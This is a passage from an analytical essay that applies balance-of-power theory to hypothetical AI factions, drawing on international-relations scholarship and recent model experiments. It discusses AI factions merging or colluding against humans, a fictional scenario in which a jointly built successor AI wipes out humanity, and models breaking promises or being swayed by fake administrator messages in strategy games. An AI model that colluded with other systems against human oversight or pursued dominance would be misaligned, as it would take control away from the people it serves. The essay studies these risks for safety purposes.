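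On this account, the theory gave no reason to expect a coalition against the United States after the Cold War, because it never applied to a naval power with its rivals an ocean away. This makes balancing a regional pattern rather than a general one. Levy and Thompson think it may hold in some self-contained continental systems outside Europe. However, the Assyrian, Indian and Chinese cases were all largely continental, and in each of them one state came to dominate the others.

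### Hiding, joining and changing the rules

Schroeder doubted that balancing was the usual response to danger, even in Europe. In a 1994 article, *Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory*, he argued that threatened states often hid, by declaring neutrality or by ignoring the danger and hoping it would pass. Others bandwagoned, which he thought smaller powers did more often than balancing. Still others tried to transcend the problem by creating rules and agreements that would remove the source of the conflict. States often fell back on balancing when these responses had failed.

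Schroeder draws many examples from the wars against France. Prussia stayed neutral from 1795 to 1806, Spain allied with France in 1796, and sixteen German states joined a confederation under Napoleon's protection in 1806. Russia changed sides in 1807 after Napoleon defeated it. Schroeder considers the settlement of 1815 a successful attempt at transcending.

States resisted France well before Napoleon's Russian disaster. Britain fought France almost continuously from 1793, and groups of powers went to war with it in 1798–99, 1805, 1806 and 1809. These efforts failed because Napoleon defeated the powers, often before they could combine. States that hid in one year also fought in another, so a count of strategies depends on the length of the period used to classify each state's behaviour.

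Waltz's defence is again that his theory predicts results, not the policies of particular states. He also distinguishes changes *within* a system from changes *of* the system. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, he accepts that new weapons and means of transport have large effects but argues that international politics remains a self-help system as long as anarchy lasts. He could say the same of the rules of 1815. The point about results is a fair reply to Schroeder's European examples, where the result was usually a balance, but it does not help with ancient China, where no balance resulted.

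Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman replied in 1995 that hiding and bandwagoning can also be forms of self-help. A weak state that joins the stronger side may be protecting itself in the only way it can. They are right, but it follows that a wish to survive can lead a state away from balancing, and the automatic view depends on that wish leading states to balance.

Other realists changed the theory. Stephen Walt had already proposed that states balance against threats, judged by a rival's closeness, offensive weapons and apparent intentions as well as its total power. This explains why Western Europe joined the United States against the weaker Soviet Union. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, argued that theorists had concentrated on satisfied states and neglected ambitious ones. A state that wants more land may join a conqueror in the hope of a share rather than out of fear.

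Schweller's disagreement with the usual view also matters for policy. If states usually balance, a setback in one region will provoke local resistance, so a prudent great power can limit its commitments to the places that matter most to it. But small defeats can spread if states usually bandwagon, because others will rush to join the winner.

Vasquez, in *The Power of Power Politics*, thought these revisions were themselves a bad sign. He applied the philosopher Imre Lakatos's standard that a research programme degenerates when its supporters keep changing it to absorb contrary evidence without discovering anything new. One realist said that states balance against power, another that they balance against threats, and a third that ambitious states bandwagon. Almost anything a state did would then support some version of realism.

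When a shorter form of Vasquez's argument appeared in 1997, Waltz, Walt, Schweller, the Elmans, and Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder all published replies. Walt replied that his theory explained alliances that the older one had got wrong. That is a good defence of his own theory, which makes definite predictions and can fail. Vasquez's charge is more convincing against anyone who switches between versions to fit the evidence.

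"Soft balancing" is a clearer case of stretching the idea of balancing. After 2000, some scholars used the term for other powers' diplomatic efforts to restrain the United States without a military alliance. Critics cited by Kaufman and colleagues replied that these efforts were ordinary diplomatic friction. If a vote against American policy counts as balancing, hardly any evidence could disprove the theory.

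### Which versions survive

In 2009 the political scientist Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on the balance of power and summarised his conclusions in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a post on the academic blog Duck of Minerva. He judged that the stronger versions of the theory could not survive the combined arguments and evidence, but that a weak version could if its supporters separated the mechanisms Waltz described from his predictions about the system as a whole.

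The weak version holds that states under anarchy watch one another's power, and that some of them arm, copy their rivals or form alliances. It does not predict whether a balance will result, and Greek, Chinese and European history all fit it easily. But, as Duck of Minerva notes, theories of hegemony also hold that anarchy makes relative power important, so the weak version gives no reason to expect balance rather than domination.

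More recent work has not restored the stronger claim. Chase-Dunn and Zhai (2025), in *The Rise and Decline of U.S. Hegemony In Evolutionary Perspective*, report that all complex, hierarchical world-systems have had sequences in which a single polity rose to power over the others. They did not test whether states balance. A hegemon's rise and later decline is compatible with resistance that works slowly, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that resistance normally comes in time to prevent hegemony.

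The contrived view has not been tested as thoroughly. Nexon complained that there was no well-developed research on balancing as a norm, or on why leaders find it useful to justify policies by appealing to the balance. A thorough test would require evidence of what rulers believed before anyone knew who would win. Such evidence is especially hard to find for Assyria, because much of what survives about its enemies' alliances comes from the inscriptions of the Assyrian kings who defeated them.

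## Whether AI factions would want to keep a balance

An AI faction is one or more AI systems that act together for goals that other AI systems and humans do not share. To keep a balance by choice, a faction would have to prefer leaving its rivals in place to defeating or joining them. Historians can use treaties and inscriptions to argue about what past rulers wanted, but AI factions have left no such record, so anyone asking whether they would keep a balance has to reason from the goals they might have.

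Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, doubts that such factions need to exist. In *The Resource Frame*, which he revised in January 2026, he argues that people picture AI as a creature because every intelligence they have met evolved, and evolution favored organisms that preserved themselves. Developers select AI models for doing tasks well and don't train them to survive. Drexler therefore describes AI as a resource that people can divide up and direct. If developers keep building it that way, any balance of power will be among the humans who command the AI.

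Drexler accepts that AI systems could acquire lasting goals, either by imitating the human behaviour in their training data or by design. He also accepts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a system pursuing almost any lasting goal has reason to survive and gather resources, since both help it to succeed. This would give an AI faction the wish to survive that Waltz's theory requires, but it would not give the faction a reason to want its rivals to survive.

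### Bidding, balancing or merging

Suppose that faction A judges every outcome by the share of the world's resources that ends up serving its goals. To A, a bid for dominance is worth its chance of winning minus its losses in the struggle, and a balance is worth the share it would keep. If A has a 0.4 chance of winning, would lose 0.1 in the struggle and would keep 0.35 under a balance, a bid is worth only 0.3, so A holds back. If its chance of winning rises to 0.5, a bid is worth 0.4, so A makes one.

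In the first case, A holds back because its chance of winning is too low, not because it believes in balance. It would stop holding back as soon as that chance passed 45 per cent, so the balance is automatic and not very secure.

A has a third option, which rulers of states have rarely had. It could make a binding agreement with its rivals to pursue a weighted mixture of all their goals, perhaps by building a successor system and handing it everything they own. Suppose that A controls 0.4 of the resources under the balance but uses 0.05 to watch and guard against its rivals, which leaves 0.35 for its goals. A merged system does not have to guard against itself, so if A's goals get a weight of 0.4 in the merger, A gains the 0.05 it would have used on vigilance.

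| A's option | Value if its chance of winning is 0.4 | Value if its chance is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bid for dominance | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Keep the balance | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Merge, with a weight of 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the second case A would probably demand a larger weight, and its rivals would have reason to agree, because A will otherwise fight. If each faction's weight equals its chance of winning, each gets what it could expect from a war without the losses of fighting one. On these numbers a balance is never A's best option. It appeals only to factions that cannot win without heavy losses and cannot trust one another enough to merge.

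If betrayal would leave A with nothing, merging is better for A than keeping the balance only if A is more than 87.5 per cent sure that the agreement will hold. A more expensive arms race makes merging more attractive. If vigilance reduced A's payoff by 0.15 instead of 0.05, the balance would be worth 0.25 to A, and the threshold would fall to 62.5 per cent.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Merger can produce a singleton, as can conquest. Bostrom says a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, but a good one could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might never solve, which is one reason to favour it. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) considers how a world of several powerful AI systems might still become a singleton, for example through a treaty. A reader's 2020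 summary of the book lists avoiding wars and arms races among the gains from such a treaty.

### Attitudes to risk

The comparison assumes that A acts as a single agent, knows its odds, gets nothing if it loses, and expects the balance to last. It also assumes that each additional share of resources is worth as much to A as the one before, which makes A indifferent to risk. Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* that people and states are not usually indifferent to risk. Few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. An AI system that wanted to make as many of something as possible might take that bet at slightly better odds, and so be more willing to gamble than any government.

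Suppose instead that the value of a share to A grows only with its square root. A guaranteed share of 0.35 is then worth 0.59 to A, compared with 1 for owning everything. Even if the struggle itself caused no losses, A would not bid unless its chance of winning was above 59 per cent. A faction that values only total control, by contrast, gets nothing from a share of 0.35 and has reason to bid at almost any odds.

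Drexler thinks AI could make powers more cautious. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he argues that if AI expands the world's resources a thousandfold, the difference between holding 50 and 90 per cent of them will matter much less than making sure the expansion happens. Suppose a power has 1 unit today and would have 500 after peaceful growth, 900 after a successful bid for the larger share, and 1 after a failed bid. If it values every doubling equally, it should bid only if its chance of success is above 91 per cent. He adds that nobody can be that confident of winning, because secret capabilities and the outcome of a conflict between AI systems are too uncertain.

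This is a good argument about governments, the powers he mainly has in mind. It applies to AI factions only if they also value each further gain less than the last, and intelligence doesn't guarantee that they would.

### How long the balance would stay attractive

A's chance of winning would change with the technology. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Beren (2026) argues that a self-improving AI could defeat all the others outright only if its lead over them were much longer than the time it takes to double its abilities. Training a successor commonly took three to six months when Beren wrote in January 2026, so a system three months ahead of its rivals would complete one round of improvement at most. It would then have to use its greater intelligence to win before they caught up, most plausibly by breaking into their computers and sabotaging them. Faster methods of improvement would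 shorten the lead it needs.

A faction might also win slowly, by growing a little faster than the others every year. Beren doubts this because in multiplayer strategy games, when a leader could beat any single opponent, the others see the danger and combine. The players usually end up in two large, evenly matched coalitions. Beren admits that the effect is stronger in games than in history, because players communicate instantly and care only about winning, whereas states had slow messengers and other concerns. AI factions might resemble the players more closely than states did. But fast communication alone cannot hold a coalition together. The Chinese states fell to Qin even though they had recognised the danger and talked about it for a century.

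Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that a later technological breakthrough could end a balance that had survived the arrival of the first very powerful AI systems. A faction that foresaw this might act first. Suppose A expects a rival's discovery to reduce A's share permanently from 0.35 to 0.2. A bid worth 0.3 today is then better than waiting, even though A's odds have not improved. Merging on today's terms would be better still for A, but the rival would rather negotiate after its discovery. This is Morgenthau's problem of preventive war, and AI research could create it far more often than the slow growth of populations and industries did.

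*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds work on decentralised AI, notes that the mere prospect of one project taking over could provoke its rivals into striking first. The danger applies to governments with nuclear weapons as well as to AI factions.

### Reasons to want living rivals

In all these cases A puts up with its rivals because it would lose too much by getting rid of them. David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, argues that powerful AI systems might want rivals. He starts from markets, science, courts, democracy and sport, in which competitors expose one another's mistakes. Brin (2023) wanted the leading AI systems to have separate identities, so that they could be rivals, and to receive rewards such as memory and processing power for revealing one another's faults. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul*, he compares the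 proof of identity each would carry to a driver's licence.

Humans would have to set up such a balance, and the AI systems might one day be strong enough to abolish it. In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Brin gives two reasons why they might keep it. The first is that open competition has produced far more wealth and discovery than hierarchies have, and an intelligent ruler would almost certainly notice this. The second is the apparent absence of other civilisations in the universe. AI systems might conclude from it that civilisations tend to fall under one ruler and stagnate, and decide to try something else. Brin concedes that creating rivals is "an inconvenience" for an AI that already rules alone.

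The second reason is weak, because the silence could have many other explanations, such as life being extremely rare. The first reason could make a real difference. If competition made the total 50 per cent larger, A's share of 0.35 would be worth 0.525, and A would need a chance of winning above 62.5 per cent before it bid.

But this gives A a reason to want competition, not necessarily independent rivals, since a dominant AI could run competing research groups and remain in charge of them all. Brin thinks an AI could easily divide itself into units but might struggle to keep them competing sincerely. He also wants a light "overmind" to regulate the competition, since competitive systems decay when nobody enforces their rules. His proposal is therefore closer to the checks and balances of the American constitution than to a balance under anarchy.

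The investor Albert Wenger argues in *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (artificial superintelligences) that fear could restrain a superintelligence. It would expect others to attack it if it tried to dominate them, so it might stay inconspicuous and avoid accumulating too many resources. This restraint would not require shared values, but it would make strength much harder to measure. If every faction hides what it has, each must guard against more than it can see, and vigilance takes more effort.

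### Agreements at human expense

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, researchers who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, think AI systems would find it easier to deal with one another than with us. They aren't sure there would be several systems of similar ability. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they write that if there were, the systems might merge, build a joint successor, or stay separate and respect one another's property. The systems could inspect one another's minds for signs of dishonesty, or redesign themselves to be easier to trust. Humans could offer nothing comparable, and could not tell a fair design for a successor from one that would cheat them.

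The scenario *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, contains a detailed example. In one of its two endings, the leading American and Chinese AI systems both secretly have goals that their makers never intended. They do not trust each other and cannot fully understand each other's minds, so they design a simpler successor, Consensus-1, with tools that both understand. The governments believe that Consensus-1 will serve both nations under a peace treaty, but it actually pursues a compromise between the two systems' goals, and it later wipes out humanity. The two systems merge rather than keep a balance, for much the same reasons as A would. The scenario is fiction and cannot show that real systems would behave this way, but it makes clear the conditions they would need to do so.

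Humans in such a bargain would be like the third power in the earlier example, which had a weight of 10 between two rivals with 45 each. They can act as the balancer only while the two AI factions cannot agree with each other. If the factions can agree, each keeps 45 in a deal that includes humans and gets up to 50 in one that excludes them. Humans are then safe only if the factions would lose more than they gained by taking the humans' 10. The balance between the factions could survive the seizure, as the balance among Austria, Prussia and Russia survived the partitions of Poland.

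*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a 2023 post on an online forum, explains why a weak party tends to fail when it tries to play stronger rivals against each other. It imagines a member of a tribe who tries this with two colonising nations. The nations hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but they talk constantly and understand each other well. Each soon learns of the scheme, and they can make each other better offers than the tribe can. The post argues that powerful rivals often exploit weaker people together, without any loyalty between them, because they negotiate with each other more often and more precisely.

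A reader replied that this overlooks differences among the AI systems. Those that partly share human goals would have reason to ally with one another and with humans. The rest might then unite against them, producing two coalitions like the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. This is plausible if some of the stronger systems do care about humans. But then their goals are the main protection for people, and the balance helps only by keeping those systems from losing.

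### Whether property rights would include humans

In *The case for AI property rights* (last edited in January 2026), Guive Assadi thinks that AI systems might leave humans alone for selfish reasons. He proposes giving them the right to earn wages and own property, so that they would have something to lose if the legal order collapsed. If a group of AI systems robbed humans, every other property owner would wonder who was next, and people would invest less. He observes that the other 49 American states could easily overpower Alaska and take property worth about a trillion dollars, but this would destroy confidence that anyone's property was safe.

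In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein had similarly proposed giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. They expect many small, profitable trades to make peace worth more than violence to both sides. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Assadi says that their version assumes AI systems will still want to hire humans, for example to maintain data centres. His own version is meant to work even after human labour is worthless.

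Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a rule can protect one class of owners without protecting another. People who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that the farmer will rob the neighbours. Similarly, AI systems could respect one another's property and ignore ours.

Assadi takes this possibility seriously and calls it a rival focal point, a rule that everyone can settle on because it is easy to recognise. He thinks this rule would be hard to use if many kinds of AI developed gradually inside a shared economy, with people and AI systems working in the same firms. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it does not seize his stock. A sudden encounter between humans and a separate society of powerful AI systems would be much more dangerous, and Assadi compares it to the British colonisation of Tasmania. He accepts that an AI able to win by itself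 would not need anyone's property rights, but he puts the chance of the rapid self-improvement that might produce one at only 5 to 10 per cent.

The argument depends on how easily AI systems could distinguish themselves as a group. Eighteenth-century rulers distinguished great powers from everyone else even though the two groups traded with each other, so a shared economy may blur the distinction without removing it.

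### Whether AI systems would act together at all

Drexler disputes the idea that AI systems would inevitably unite against humans. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists conditions that make collusion easier: few participants, similar histories and goals, free communication, repeated dealings whose results everyone can observe, and a plan that still works if some participants refuse. Developers can create the opposite conditions by having many different systems propose plans, criticise them and audit the results, with limited communication between systems and no memory of earlier rounds. A single honest critic may then be enough to expose a plot. Drexler adds that companies have ordinary reasons to build systems this way, because competing proposals and independent checks improve the work.

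Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI factions would want to keep a balance. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, they imagine a few children who nominally govern a city of sociopaths. The sociopaths start out in warring factions, and the children reward informers from a treasure chest. The arrangement lasts until the sociopaths are strong enough to take the chest.

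The two sides describe different systems. Drexler's components do limited tasks inside a structure that humans control, and his argument is strong as long as they stay inside it. The sociopaths have lasting aims and can act on the world directly. AI factions are by definition more like the sociopaths, so Drexler's conditions are a better guide to preventing factions than to dividing them once they exist.

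### What could replace a moral consensus

Morgenthau thought that rival princes had held back because they shared standards, which came partly from a common upbringing. For AI systems, the nearest equivalent to that upbringing is training. Developers in different countries train their models on much of the same human writing and could also teach them similar rules of conduct. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that designers might make superintelligent AI humble, cautious and multilateral. A faction with those traits might keep the balance even with a 0.5 chance of winning, because it would doubt its own estimate and hesitate to impose its goals on everyone else.

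Common training is not enough if each faction doubts that it worked on the others. A cautious system can still strike first if it fears that its rival is not cautious. The training may also teach systems to seek power, since human writing is full of people who do. Even if the factions shared standards, those standards might not cover humans. *Cooperation*, a chapter of the AI Safety Book, warns that competition between groups can teach agents to cooperate within their own group, which could lead AI systems to favour one another over people. Some experiments have found language models siding with other models, though this doesn't show that they would form a faction.

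Similar goals could reduce the need for shared standards, but only if the factions can achieve their goals together. Two systems that both want to cure diseases can divide the work, but two that each want to be the sole ruler cannot both succeed. Frederick the Great and Maria Theresa, for example, both wanted Silesia and went to war over it. If two systems want exactly the same outcome and do not care which of them brings it about, they are effectively one faction and have no need to balance each other.

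Reasoning alike might help AI systems cooperate even where their goals differ. The *Common-Sense Case* post sets out an argument that very capable systems would converge on the best methods of making decisions. Each could then predict the others by examining its own reasoning, and would know that if it decided to cooperate, so would they. They could keep an agreement they had never discussed, and humans, who reason differently, would have no part in it. Assadi thinks it is quite unclear how important this kind of coordination is. It seems to require the systems to make decisions in very nearly the same way, and each to know this about the others, which is a lot to expect of rivals with different designers.

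Enforceable agreements would make consensus less necessary. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes work by Andrew Critch and colleagues on programs that read one another's code before deciding whether to cooperate, so that each can check how the other will respond. Assadi doubts that this would carry over easily to today's AI, because the neural networks behind it are opaque even to themselves. Two factions could jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce their agreement, but one might hide a flaw that the other, if less capable, might be unable to find. More familiar institutions, such as courts and registries for AI agents, may be needed first. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, treat the institutions that markets of such agents would need as an open question for economists.

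Better enforcement can make a balance less likely. If A is 80 per cent sure that an agreement will hold, merging is worth 0.32 to it and the balance is worth 0.35, so A stays independent, though it might still make limited promises, such as a ban on attacking one another's computers. If inspection improves and A becomes 95 per cent sure, merging is worth 0.38, so A merges. A negotiated balance therefore suits factions that trust one another enough to make small promises but not enough to merge.

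To maintain a balance of power, diplomats in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries depended on free communication, repeated dealings and some knowledge of one another's aims. Drexler lists all three among the conditions that help AI systems collude. If developers remove these conditions, AI factions will find it harder to plot against people, but also harder to negotiate restraint among themselves.

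## Whether AI factions could manage a balance

AI factions that wanted a balance would still need the five abilities that Bismarck's diplomacy depended on: estimating power, reading intentions, switching partners, making believable promises and stopping short of total victory. Nobody has yet watched AI factions attempt any of this, so the evidence comes from efforts to measure AI models' capabilities and from games in which researchers set language models against one another.

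### Measuring a rival that keeps changing

The statisticians at Vienna could take weeks to count inhabitants because populations change slowly. AI capabilities change much faster, and even well-placed observers are unsure how fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a rare attempt to find out from the inside, though it covers only one company. Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, spent eleven weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and interviewing about fifteen employees. They judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

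This figure is very uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Different ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic cooperated with METR but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help competitors. A rival faction would have to make its estimate without such cooperation. Even an exact figure for Anthropic would not show who was ahead, since a balance depends on relative strength.

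Measurement also takes time. If the pace really had doubled, Anthropic made as much progress in those eleven weeks as it would once have made in about five months. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident the acceleration was not explained by faster growth in the computing power used to train models. A rival that tracked only Anthropic's hardware would therefore have missed it, much as the powers at Vienna counted the Rhineland's people and overlooked its coal.

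Tests of AI models have trouble keeping up with them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR, describes one failed forecast. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By early March, METR already put a new model at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, but the full title of its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

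Different measures of the same models can also differ widely. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that benchmark-based estimates give task lengths 33 times greater than OpenAI's own figures for work inside the company, and 41 times greater than Google's. Task length is not the same as power, so a rival would not necessarily misjudge Google's strength by a factor of 41. But in the earlier arms race example, a possible error of 20 per cent was enough to keep two states from feeling safe.

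Developers also keep their strongest models to themselves for a while. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have concluded that the pace had hardly changed. Insiders can disagree too. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

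AI factions might eventually measure one another better than people can, since they could assign thousands of copies to the task, but they do not seem good at it yet. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an exercise in which METR asked models to design new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the tests useful.

### Reading intentions

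Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 two-player games, including one for each model against a copy of itself. Every turn, a model forecast its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The actions were ranked on a ladder that ended with all-out nuclear war, at 1,000.

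The models often predicted each other's moves well. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. But their forecasts could be badly wrong when circumstances changed. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in the open-ended games that it lost all four it played against other models. In games with a deadline it won six of eight, usually by escalating sharply when it was about to lose. Its earlier restraint had led its opponents to forecast more of the same. In one game, Gemini's reasoning included the possibility that this restraint was hiding a nuclear strike, but it still forecast something milder. German officials made a similar mistake in 1890 when they assumed that the tsar would keep avoiding republics.

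Intentions are also harder to read when they are not settled. Castlereagh had to work out what the tsar wanted, but he could assume that translating a question would not change the tsar's aims. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier research in which models' decisions changed when a crisis prompt was reworded or simply run again. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same choice about a nuclear launch in a fictional war and varied only the language of the prompt. Some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

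These games used invented countries and had no real stakes. There were only twenty-one, and those with deadlines also used different scenarios from the others. The models are already old. A model that can identify the situation as a game may also take more or fewer risks than it would if its own survival were at stake.

### Changing partners and keeping promises

Payne's games had no third power to ally with. The board game Diplomacy, in which seven powers compete for Europe, is closer to the classical balance because players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) tested each model as France in 20 games, with one small model, Devstral-Small, playing the other six powers.

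Relations usually worsened as a player's army grew, which looks like the beginning of vigilance. OpenAI's o3, however, built a large army and stayed on good terms with its neighbours. A well-liked would-be hegemon is a serious problem for a balance of power. Yet good relations may have held o3 back. It outscored another strong model, Kimi-K2, by 3.1 points when players could not send messages, but by only 0.65 when they could. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 was reluctant to take land from its friends.

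They also tested how easily a model would change its allegiance. They set up a position in which every other power was Turkey's enemy, and told Turkey to win them over in one phase of negotiation. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason or fairness. A message disguised as an administrator's command succeeded 31 per cent of the time. A state should change partners because the danger has moved, but these players were sometimes tricked into it. But all the targets ran on the same small model, and stronger models might be harder to fool.

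*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested the balance of power more directly, with 100 scenarios in which a model had to recommend either balancing or an alternative (bandwagoning, buck-passing or maximising power). The seven models' advice on alliances varied, but they differed most over escalation and intervention. They also often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Bolingbroke's ideal balancer, free of pique and affection, would give every country the same advice. But advising a state is different from acting for oneself, and these models date from 2024.

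Duffy and colleagues also counted the promises that four models made while playing France in eight games each. Gemini-2.5-Flash broke about 35 per cent of its promises and Kimi-K2 about 51 per cent. The percentage broken depended heavily on the kind of promise.

| Promise | Qwen3 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Kimi-K2 | Mistral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay neutral | 25 | 10 | 30 | 23 |
| Not attack | 34 | 19 | 49 | 29 |
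| Join an attack | 62 | 60 | 62 | 78 |
| Support another's units | 74 | 66 | 72 | 76 |

The models kept promises of neutrality best, which fits the earlier point that a government can keep a limited promise more easily than a broad one. But a balance also needs coalitions, and the models usually broke their promises to fight alongside someone. Some of these failures were probably mistakes rather than betrayals, because the game rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid and the AI judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise.

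Payne found a more calculated kind of unreliability. Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time on the lower part of the ladder, but in the middle it did more than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. A faction that behaved like this could build a misleadingly good record by keeping many small agreements, then break an important one.

### Stopping short of victory

Payne gave the models eight ways to make concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but they never used any of them. When ahead, they more often pressed on than consolidated, although Claude never started an all-out nuclear war. These results are poor evidence about moderation, because the winner had no later round in which a surviving opponent could be useful. Diplomacy has the same defect as a test, because Duffy and colleagues scored each model on how long it survived, how many supply centres it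 held and how early it won, and gave it no credit for leaving a rival in existence.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini in 320 games that rewarded restraint. Each player either attacked or did nothing, and any attack ended the game. Players did best by attacking alone, second best if nobody attacked, and worst if they were attacked while doing nothing.

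| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players | 65% |
| Three players | 81% |
| Two players who can send public messages | 42.5% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |

The three-player result is weaker evidence against a world of several factions than it seems. If each player in the two-player game attacked independently with a probability of 41 per cent, 65 per cent of games would end in war. Adding a third player with the same probability would raise this to 79 per cent, even if no player became more fearful. This check is rough because some models were much more aggressive than others, which would lower the expected figure. More importantly, the game did not let two players combine against an attacker, so it left out balancing altogether.

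The known ending matters more, because a player who attacks in the tenth and last round has nothing later to lose. Each player should therefore expect an attack in that round and strike in the ninth instead, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. AI factions that expected a decisive breakthrough at a particular date would have a similar reason to attack early. GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines is consistent with this.

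Restraint may also depend on equality. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), groups of four agents shared a resource for twelve rounds, and cooperation was fragile when some agents had more power over the resource than others. The agents could not talk, punish one another or form coalitions, which are the usual means of restraining a strong member. A proper test of Gulick's moderation would need a beaten rival that might be useful later and a third power that might become dangerous. Kaplan designed a similar game for human players, and researchers could run a version of it with models.

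### Commitments that rivals can check

AI systems could still have advantages over statesmen. They can exchange proposals in seconds, and a ruler cannot dismiss one over domestic policy unless he controls the computers it runs on. Chupilkin's results suggest that even unenforceable promises reduce fighting. But factions that respond within seconds would have little time to explain an accidental escalation. Payne's game sometimes replaced a chosen move with a more violent one, and only the player who had moved knew it was an accident. These accidents caused both of the all-out nuclear wars that GPT-5.2 reached.

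AI factions' largest potential advantage is that a program can show others its code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that read each other before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 5 and the other player scores 0.

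One program, CliqueBot, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two CliqueBots get 3 each. If one player switches to a program that defects, the other player's CliqueBot defects too, because the programs no longer match, and the player who switched gets only 1. Neither player gains by switching, but a difference of one character between the programs is enough to end the cooperation.

DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is more flexible. It cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two copies of DupocBot will cooperate with each other if they search far enough, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement itself.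 Here the statement is that both copies cooperate. If a short enough proof existed, both would find it and cooperate, making the statement true. The system can verify this reasoning, so the proof exists.

In the five-power region, B and C might each wait for the other to resist A. If each could commit to fight A whenever it could prove the other would too, neither would have to fear fighting alone. In July 1914, Britain's partners and enemies would have learned a great deal if they had been able to read British foreign policy.

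Real systems are much harder to read than DupocBot. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recalls a 2013 tournament in which analysing an opponent's program was so unreliable that the top finishers didn't rely on it. Language models have made this easier, and in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) they wrote programs that examined an opponent's code and adapted to it. But these programs were short, and nobody can yet prove in this way what a large neural network will do. Duclaux and colleagues therefore also studied programs with only partial information about each other. In their experiments, greater transparency led to more cooperation. They regard transparency as a danger as much as a benefit, because AI systems that humans have set to check one another could use it to collude.

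Even a perfect proof would cover only what a program does with the information it receives. B and C could prove that they would both fight once A passed 40 per cent of the region's strength. They would still have to measure A's strength, and A could try to corrupt the measurement. An irrevocable commitment would also prevent B from changing sides if C later became the greater threat, unless the code already allowed for this.

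### When copies share a mistake

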